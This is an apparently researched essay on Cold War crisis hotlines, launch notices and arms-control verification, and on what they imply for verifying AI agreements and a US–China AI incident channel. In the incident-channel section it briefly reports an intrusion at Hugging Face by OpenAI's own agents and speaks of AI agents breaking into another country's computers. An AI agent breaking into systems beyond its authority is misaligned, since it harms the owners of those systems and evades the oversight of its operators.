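On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is a single sentence in the accounts of the meeting, with no legal force, defined terms or provision for inspections. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it. In September 2026, according to Axios, they also announced a channel for AI incidents, but they have published no rules for carrying out the Lima commitment.

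Russia is not part of it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could order missile launches if nuclear bombs were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost. A few officers in a bunker still had to act, so even Perimeter arguably kept a person in control.

Human control is most useful when the person has the time and means to check a warning. Petrov could doubt the satellites because he knew their weaknesses and could wait for the radar. If one AI system combines the satellite, radar and intelligence reports before an officer sees them, he cannot check one against another. If he also has only five minutes, he will probably accept the system's conclusion.

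## How did hostile governments talk and check each other's promises?

A president who wants to know what a rival leader intends has to ask him, and in October 1962 that was slow. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, because it had to go through the American embassy in Moscow and be coded and translated. When Khrushchev agreed two days later to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on Radio Moscow, partly because a broadcast was quicker than a diplomatic message. Over the next thirty years the two governments developed faster ways to talk and, with more difficulty, ways to check each other's claims.

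### The hotline

Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. The hotline used teleprinters, which print typed messages at the far end, rather than the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. Officials preferred text because a leader on the telephone might say something rash, or an interpreter might mistranslate. A printed message also gave advisers time to think and left a record. Operators sent test messages every hour so they would soon notice a broken line.

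The first serious use of the hotline came on 5 June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war. By Robert McNamara's account, he learned that morning that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was trying to reach President Johnson, and that the line ended in the Pentagon, so he had to tell his staff to connect it to the White House. The two governments exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Johnson used the line to explain that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the Egyptian coast to help the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israel had attacked.

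On 10 June Kosygin warned over the hotline that Moscow might take military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria. Johnson's advisers asked Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington, to check the Russian original, and he confirmed that it contained the word "military". Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria and pressed Israel to stop, and a ceasefire took effect that day. Israel had by then taken most of what it wanted, so the hotline may not have prevented a wider war. But the message about the aircraft removed an obvious chance of a mistake, and because the hotline carried written messages, Thompson could check Kosygin's exact words, which he could not have done after a telephone call.

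The hotline did not guarantee honest answers. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely in the 1960s, and some captains enjoyed doing so. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 banned mock attacks, including aiming guns at a passing ship, and banned pilots from performing stunts over ships or dropping objects near them. It also banned shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. American aircraft had done something similar to the submarine B-59 in 1962. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships and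 did not cover submerged submarines, which continued to collide.

Naval officers from both sides met almost every year to review the past year's incidents, often with photographs. They kept the meetings technical and mostly out of the newspapers. By a commonly cited American count, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year soon after the agreement. The count is rough, and improving relations may explain some of the drop. Better evidence comes from October 1973, when large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean during another Middle East war and avoided serious collisions.

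The agreement helped prevent accidents because both navies wanted to avoid them and each could see for itself what the other's ships were doing. It did not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters where Washington did not recognise Moscow's claim.

### Notice of missile launches

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff exchange routine notices and leave crises to the hotline. Since an agreement in May 1988, each side has given the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the date, the launch area and the expected impact area. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian analyst Igor Korotchenko says the notices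 let crews track an expected launch as a test and make them less likely to mistake it for an attack.

The receiving government can check such a notice with its own satellites and radars, which will show whether one missile rises from the right place on the right day. But the notice has to reach the crews watching for launches. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear strike.

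The notices have continued even after relations became much less friendly. The United States and Russia still carry out the 1988 agreement, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. Russia's foreign ministry confirmed in August 2026 that it notifies Washington on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

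China and the United States have no equivalent. After China tested a long-range missile from a submarine in 2026, 41 countries, including the United States, called on all governments to give at least 24 hours' notice. They complained in a statement published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry that recent tests in the Pacific had come without enough notice or detail. EEAS's *EU Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* urges China to join the Hague Code of Conduct, under which 145 countries share launch notices. The code sets no clear deadline for these notices, so joining would not guarantee a full day's warning.

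### When nobody answers

American officials have repeatedly failed to reach Chinese leaders in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for several days. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours unable to get senior Chinese officials to answer the telephone. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that crisis lines to China had rung for hours in empty rooms. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

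This happens by choice, not because of faulty equipment. Chinese officials seldom speak until the leadership has agreed on what to say, and some think a reliable line would encourage Americans to take more risks near China's coast. China also refuses to talk as a form of protest. It suspended meetings on maritime safety in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since.

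China and the United States were in fairly frequent contact in November 2026. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports those talks and a separate meeting in Washington on crisis communication. Relations were good that month, so the meetings don't show that either side would answer the other when relations were bad. The American and Russian militaries kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*, though they were close to a war in which a mistake could bring them into direct conflict.

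### From listening to looking inside

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, which talking does not show. The main problem was finding something that outsiders could count without learning more than its owner would tolerate.

Distant seismometers can often tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. In 1963 they could not do so reliably for small events, so the United States wanted to inspect seven suspicious sites in the Soviet Union each year. Khrushchev offered two or three. The treaty of that August therefore exempted underground tests and banned those in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect through fallout, sound and satellites without sending inspectors into the other's territory.

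Seismology has improved greatly since then, and an international network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. A country can still muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly that year to discuss American claims that China had resumed testing.

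The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. Satellites could photograph a silo during the months it took to build, and each side promised not to hide its launchers or interfere with the other's satellites. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their totals of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s while they kept to the launcher limit.

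The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. American inspectors also lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a factory in Utah. The banned Soviet SS-20 closely resembled the permitted SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure without opening the missile.

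American negotiators first asked for the right to inspect anywhere at any time. When Moscow accepted in 1987, Washington backed away from the idea because intelligence agencies and defence firms did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, though American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under a later agreement. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a new missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied.

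The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range weapons and allowed a dozen kinds of inspection. Its 2010 successor, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base, and the host had to show them its front end with the warheads covered, so that they could count the warheads but not study the design. By the State Department's count, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023.

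| Agreement | Object counted | Main method | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Explosions above ground, under water or in space | Air samples, sound, satellites | None |
| SALT, 1972 | Silos and submarine tubes | Satellites | A promise not to hide them |
| INF, 1987 | Missiles and launchers | Inspectors at bases and factories | Foreigners at the factory gate |
| START, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Launchers and warheads | Data exchanges and short-notice visits | A look at the front of a missile |

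### How many sites must inspectors visit?

Inspectors rarely have time to visit everything, so they often choose sites at random. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, 5 of them hide a violation, and inspectors visit 20. They miss the cheating only if all 5 guilty sites are among the 80 that they leave out. The chance of that is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

They therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. The other rows below change the numbers.

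| Sites | Violations | Visits | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 68% |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 20 | 1% |

Inspectors can visit every site when the objects are few and large, such as missile factories. If there are thousands of small ones, twenty visits will probably expose widespread cheating but are very unlikely to find a handful of violations. Inspectors would need to visit about 2,000 of 10,000 sites to have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of 5 guilty ones.

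How reliable verification needs to be depends on how much damage one violation can do. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, thought verification was good enough if it revealed cheating on a militarily significant scale in time to respond. By that standard, one extra missile among a thousand is tolerable, but one laboratory with a dangerous pathogen may not be, which is part of why compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to check.

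The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If they do so only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 68 per cent to about 41 per cent. If they always do, three yearly rounds, each with a new random choice of 20 sites, raise the chance from 68 per cent to about 97 per cent, provided the cheating continues that long. But random visits only cover declared sites, so other means, such as satellites, have to find undeclared ones.

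### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia still promised to respect the limits.

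Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to those limits for another year. President Trump turned the offer down, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of agreement that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did (Star Tribune, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Six months later, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

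Both sides can still count silos, submarines and bombers from space. Without inspections, they are much less sure how many warheads each missile carries, and both have spare warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles. The informal promise is therefore weakest on warhead numbers, as SALT was.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits or steps towards them. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication system for the three powers. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. Beijing has long said that those two countries must make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi left this condition out of his statement at the summit, but that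 is weak evidence that he has dropped it.

Sokov argues in *End of New START* that governments can negotiate measures to reduce risk even when relations are too bad for them to agree on limits on weapons. The summit fits this argument. The launch notices also support it, since they have continued without any treaty limiting the number of weapons.

### Counting chips

Some researchers want to check promises about AI in a similar way. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker compared several kinds of nuclear agreement and asked what their record implies for AI that takes thousands of specialised chips to develop. Only a few companies can make these chips, and buildings that house large numbers of them need power and cooling equipment that is easy to spot. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, record which data centre each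 one goes to, and later visit a random sample to confirm they are still there.

Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that governments managed with nuclear weapons. The preparation is substantial, because engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has been doing without exposing company secrets. Governments would also have to start with an incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly if they later wanted a treaty.

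A chip count shows how much computing power a country has but not how the country uses it. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check that use. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full account of the training. An inspector could repeat a short stretch of the declared training and see whether the result matched a chip's record. If a developer were running a secret project, some of its chips would have records that matched nothing it had declared.

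More recent work has focused on overlapping checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They say engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these technologies. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location, partly from how long its signals take to arrive. If a chip responds within a thousandth of a second, it cannot be more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

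### What chips cannot show

*The GPT Dilemma* (Alan Hickey, 2024) takes up the problem of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, that a rule banning one system and permitting another needs a difference outsiders can see. General-purpose AI offers few such differences. The same model can serve a hospital or an army, so a government that watches a rival build one may assume it is for military use. Hickey suggests agreeing on red lines, sharing information, and limiting particular weapons that use AI, which inspectors can at least find and count.

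An inspector can count drones and confirm that each one needs a person's permission to fire, but the owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. Fujimoto and Benz argue more generally that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements, which any trained expert could repeat, and that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers are trying to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, but their methods are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between governments. This objection is very strong against rules on what a model may do, but weaker against limits on computing power, because chips are physical objects.

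The other objection is that dangerous work may not need many chips. Adapting a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given result. If that number halves every eight months, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,250 in two years. The limit would have to fall too, until inspectors faced thousands of small sites instead of a few dozen large ones. A draft treaty published in 2025 by MIRI, the institute that criticised MAIM's red line, would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which might fit in a cupboard.

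Baker's case is therefore convincing for the largest training projects, but only while the most dangerous systems need them. It also depends on starting early, because chips already sold without records or smuggled past export controls are, like undeclared warheads, hard for inspectors to find.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government announced the same arrangements but called the subject AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments. The difference is probably only in wording, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred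 name for AI in general. It matters more that the two governments have not published a definition of an incident.

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone has used it since.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country is one likely trigger for a notice. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. The intrusion at Hugging Face shows why governments would need those company reports. OpenAI took several days to discover that its own agents were responsible, and the American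 government could not have told Beijing before then.

The Cold War agreements gave specific offices regular work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and follow up, the leaders' approval "produces a channel rather than a process". In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Washington and Moscow built that habit through hourly test messages and yearly naval meetings.

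Most of the proposals for the channel are modest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour exchanging technical practices over anything like an arms-control treaty. Drawing on a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled, they want senior officials and technical experts to attend together. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the newsletter logogram, proposes putting civilian agencies in charge because political quarrels may interrupt military contacts more easily. It would leave deliberate attacks by governments to other channels, a rule that would be hard to apply in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows whether it was deliberate. A Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina says China wants reciprocity and would not accept risk assessments that the United States alone had defined.

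### Who has to trust whom?

Satellites, seismometers and radars require the least trust, since a government can use them without asking its rival. The hotline and the launch notices require only that both sides want to avoid an accidental war and that someone answers or passes on the message. The record with China suggests that governments cannot assume anyone will do so.

Inspectors can count warheads without taking the host's word, but the host has to let them in and can later refuse, as Russia did. Governments should therefore base agreements as far as possible on what they can observe from outside, and use inspections for the rest. For AI, that means starting with the largest data centres, which satellites can find even if inspectors later lose access.

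Promises about software require much more trust. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Even with a written promise, neither country could see whether the other's officers were making the decisions or just approving what a machine suggested.

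Using the AI incident channel to report laboratory accidents would require a good deal of trust, because the reporting government reveals a weakness and the other government cannot check the report. Much less trust would be needed to report that an AI agent has broken into computers in the other country. The affected country can compare the report with its own logs, and it will probably discover the intrusion anyway, so the government responsible gains little by keeping quiet. The two countries could start by reporting these intrusions.

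## Why did international control fail in 1946 and partly succeed in 1968?

In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a plan for an international body to take over the dangerous parts of nuclear technology everywhere. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and it had fewer than 20. The talks failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required the two powers to give up very little, and most of its members have complied with it. The two powers first limited their own missiles in 1972, when each had thousands of nuclear warheads, and that agreement was far less ambitious than the 1946 plan.

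### An authority that owned the uranium

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, began leading a committee on the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a government electricity authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recall that they had expected only to list the options. After seven weeks they agreed on a plan, usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

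The consultants thought inspection alone could not work. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner meant to do with the plutonium. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do other research and run safer reactors under licence. A country that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules, whatever it said the mine was for.

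The authority would also do advanced research, so that its staff could recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants among many countries. If the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, none would have a decisive lead.

Some of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. It relied partly on "denaturing" fissile material so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe say is not technically possible. It also assumed that uranium was scarce. The plan left open the hardest political question, which was when the United States would stop making bombs. The United States would choose that date later and would release its secrets in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year programme.

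### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Truman soon regretted the choice. Baruch rewrote parts of the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered an alternative that reversed the order of the plan's steps.

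| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | International authority | Private industry, with international checks | Each country |
| First step | Release of information in stages | Survey of resources, including Soviet ones | Ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up late, on no fixed date | Given up once controls worked | Destroyed within three months |
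| Punishment | Left mostly to later talks | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each country's own courts |

The argument soon centred on the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. Baruch wanted to remove it for atomic violations. Critics, including the American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. The US government did not hold to Baruch's principle for long. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, quotes a Senate committee's 1948 statement that no great power would let others send its troops into action without its consent.

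The order of the steps in Baruch's plan mattered more. Wallace said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the secret of how far its scientists had got. The survey Baruch proposed would have forced it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything, and the United States could then have abandoned the deal.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan at the end of December 1946. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The commission's scientists had reached agreement more easily. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) includes their finding that bombs and reactors depend on the same two raw materials, but they declined to say whether control was politically possible. The talks continued until November 1949, by which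 time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

### Whose fault was it?

Stalin probably would not have accepted any version of international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Inspectors could have found targets for American bombers, and contact with foreigners might have weakened his rule. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

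The American terms gave the Soviet Union good reasons to refuse. American estimates of the time the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, so Baruch thought he could safely insist on his terms. Wu finds that American officials worked hard to make control effective but hardly considered what would make it acceptable to the Soviets. They asked for a revolution in Soviet society and offered in return nuclear knowledge that Soviet scientists could gain on their own in a few years. In July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific.

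The sponsors of international control were also half-hearted. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was relying on the bomb to protect Europe. One scholar whom Wu cites thought that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of international control would have left the United States "naked". The American and Soviet governments were by then negotiating mainly for propaganda, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

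Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the failure in 1946. News of a Soviet spy ring made Congress more suspicious early that year, and Americans who knew little about the Soviet programme overestimated their lead. But the United States had already published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it made the bomb, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. More openness would not have removed the conflict over who would disarm first.

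Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal danger to Moscow. Wu suggests, more hopefully, that a search for common ground might at least have shown good faith. Zaidi and Dafoe are more convincing about the outcome, because Stalin decided to build a bomb long before Baruch's speech. But nobody made Stalin a balanced offer, so historians can't be sure how he would have answered one.

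Some people were ready to impose control by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also favoured threatening war. American leaders had reasons not to try. The public was tired of fighting, the air force did not know where most of the plants were, and the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

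### A threat to the nation or to humanity?

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (European Journal of International Relations, 2026) looks for an underlying cause of these quarrels. It builds on the work of the late Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied why great powers fail to act on threats to humanity. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading governments that something endangers everyone and justifies extraordinary measures. In the 1940s, many scientists and some politicians saw the bomb this way. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered this view.

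By the time most people understood the danger, armies, alliances and war plans depended on the bomb. The United States had more than 100 atomic bombs by 1949, and it and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Scholars call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people do not then agree on what it will do.

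The second half of the argument explains why governments keep nuclear weapons now. Deterrence seems to make major wars rarer but the next one much worse, so each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk on to later ones. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war would probably kill them, but few have named it among their country's main problems. The danger seems distant to them, and they feel unable to do anything about it.

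*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* attributes such failures to the system of sovereign states, which encourages officials to treat global threats as dangers humanity can live with indefinitely. Officials then see a plan that would change that system as the greater threat.

The lock-in argument explains the decades after 1949 better than it explains 1946. Even if Truman had been fully convinced, he would have needed Stalin's agreement. Lock-in has also been incomplete. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory, and the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But no great power has given up all its weapons, and the states that did had few bombs or had inherited them.

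### Atoms for Peace and the inspectors

President Eisenhower tried a more modest approach in December 1953. Under his Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared reactors and training with countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) calls it a weaker version of the authority planned in 1946, because it inspects nuclear material but does not own the mines or plants. By 1957, prospectors had found so much uranium that owning it all was no longer practical.

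The agency's safeguards work like an audit. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure samples, count fuel rods, seal containers and check camera footage. For each period they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 45 and ends with 103. Two kilograms are missing, which could be a measurement error or the start of a theft. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb. Auditing works very well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well in a large plant that handles liquids and powders. If such a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. The consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid this weakness by putting such plants under international ownership.

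Sharing nuclear technology also helped some countries move towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

### The bargain of 1968

In the early 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight countries that might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* gives them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Neither superpower wanted this. The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany, and the United States did not want to be drawn into a nuclear war started by an ally. The two superpowers began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965.

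The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allowed the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

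The 1968 treaty avoided the main obstacles of 1946. Neither superpower had to disarm first or admit inspectors to its bomb factories, and both benefited from stopping other countries from building bombs. Most of the countries that did have to accept inspection had no bombs to give up.

The early treaty was still weak, and Asterisk compares it to a white picket fence. France and China did not join until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out, and several of them were working on weapons. About 190 states now belong to the treaty.

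### How much did the treaty achieve?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, compared with the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared. Four of the eight countries on McNamara's shorter list built them (China, India, Israel and South Africa), though only China and Israel had them by 1973. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, built none.

The treaty may not have caused this restraint. Japan and West Germany had American protection. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret weapons work, and could threaten to withdraw troops or reactor fuel. States that did not want a bomb were the most likely to sign, so a simple comparison of members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. No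 such correction can be perfect, but their result makes it hard to argue that the treaty had no effect. American pressure and the treaty probably depended on each other, since Washington could use the inspectors' evidence and hold members to the promise they had signed.

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but IAEA inspectors checked only the material it declared and missed a large secret nuclear programme. They discovered it after the Gulf War of 1991, some of it at a site they had been visiting. Part of the programme used electromagnetic separation, one of the Manhattan Project's methods. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must give inspectors access to more places and let them take environmental samples, such as wall swabs, which can reveal particles of enriched uranium.

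In North Korea the inspectors did catch the violation, when their samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency demanded access to two more sites, and North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision during talks with the United States, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. China, which had a veto on the Security Council, was unwilling to risk its neighbour's collapse, and a war could have destroyed Seoul. Baruch was right that finding a violation is useless if nobody will punish it, but removing the veto would not have made an attack on North Korea less dangerous.

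In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. Governments may therefore enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty's aims themselves if they doubt it will work. The Quincy Institute argues that cooperation against proliferation has broken down in recent years, although the United States, Russia and China still have an interest in it.

### A treaty without inspectors

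The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States had decided in 1969 to give up its biological weapons, which it considered of little military use.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and began violating it almost at once. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, developed antibiotic-resistant plague and prepared to produce anthrax on a vast scale. Western governments learned the program's size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek,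 Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 was an early sign of Soviet cheating, but Moscow could deny it for 13 years because no inspector had the right to visit.

Inspectors might not have caught Biopreparat either, since the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Declared stocks of bacteria also mean little, because a few cells can be grown into tonnes. Governments spent six years negotiating inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its companies and biodefence laboratories. Both objections had some merit, but even weak inspections would have made a programme with dozens of sites harder to hide. The convention still has a permanent staff of only about four people, while the IAEA has about 2,500.

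### An IAEA for AI

Horowitz and Kahn note that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as a model for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a broader proposal by Haydn Belfield that combines national rules based on computing power, an agency like the IAEA, a chip agreement like the NPT, and an American-led partnership to build frontier AI.

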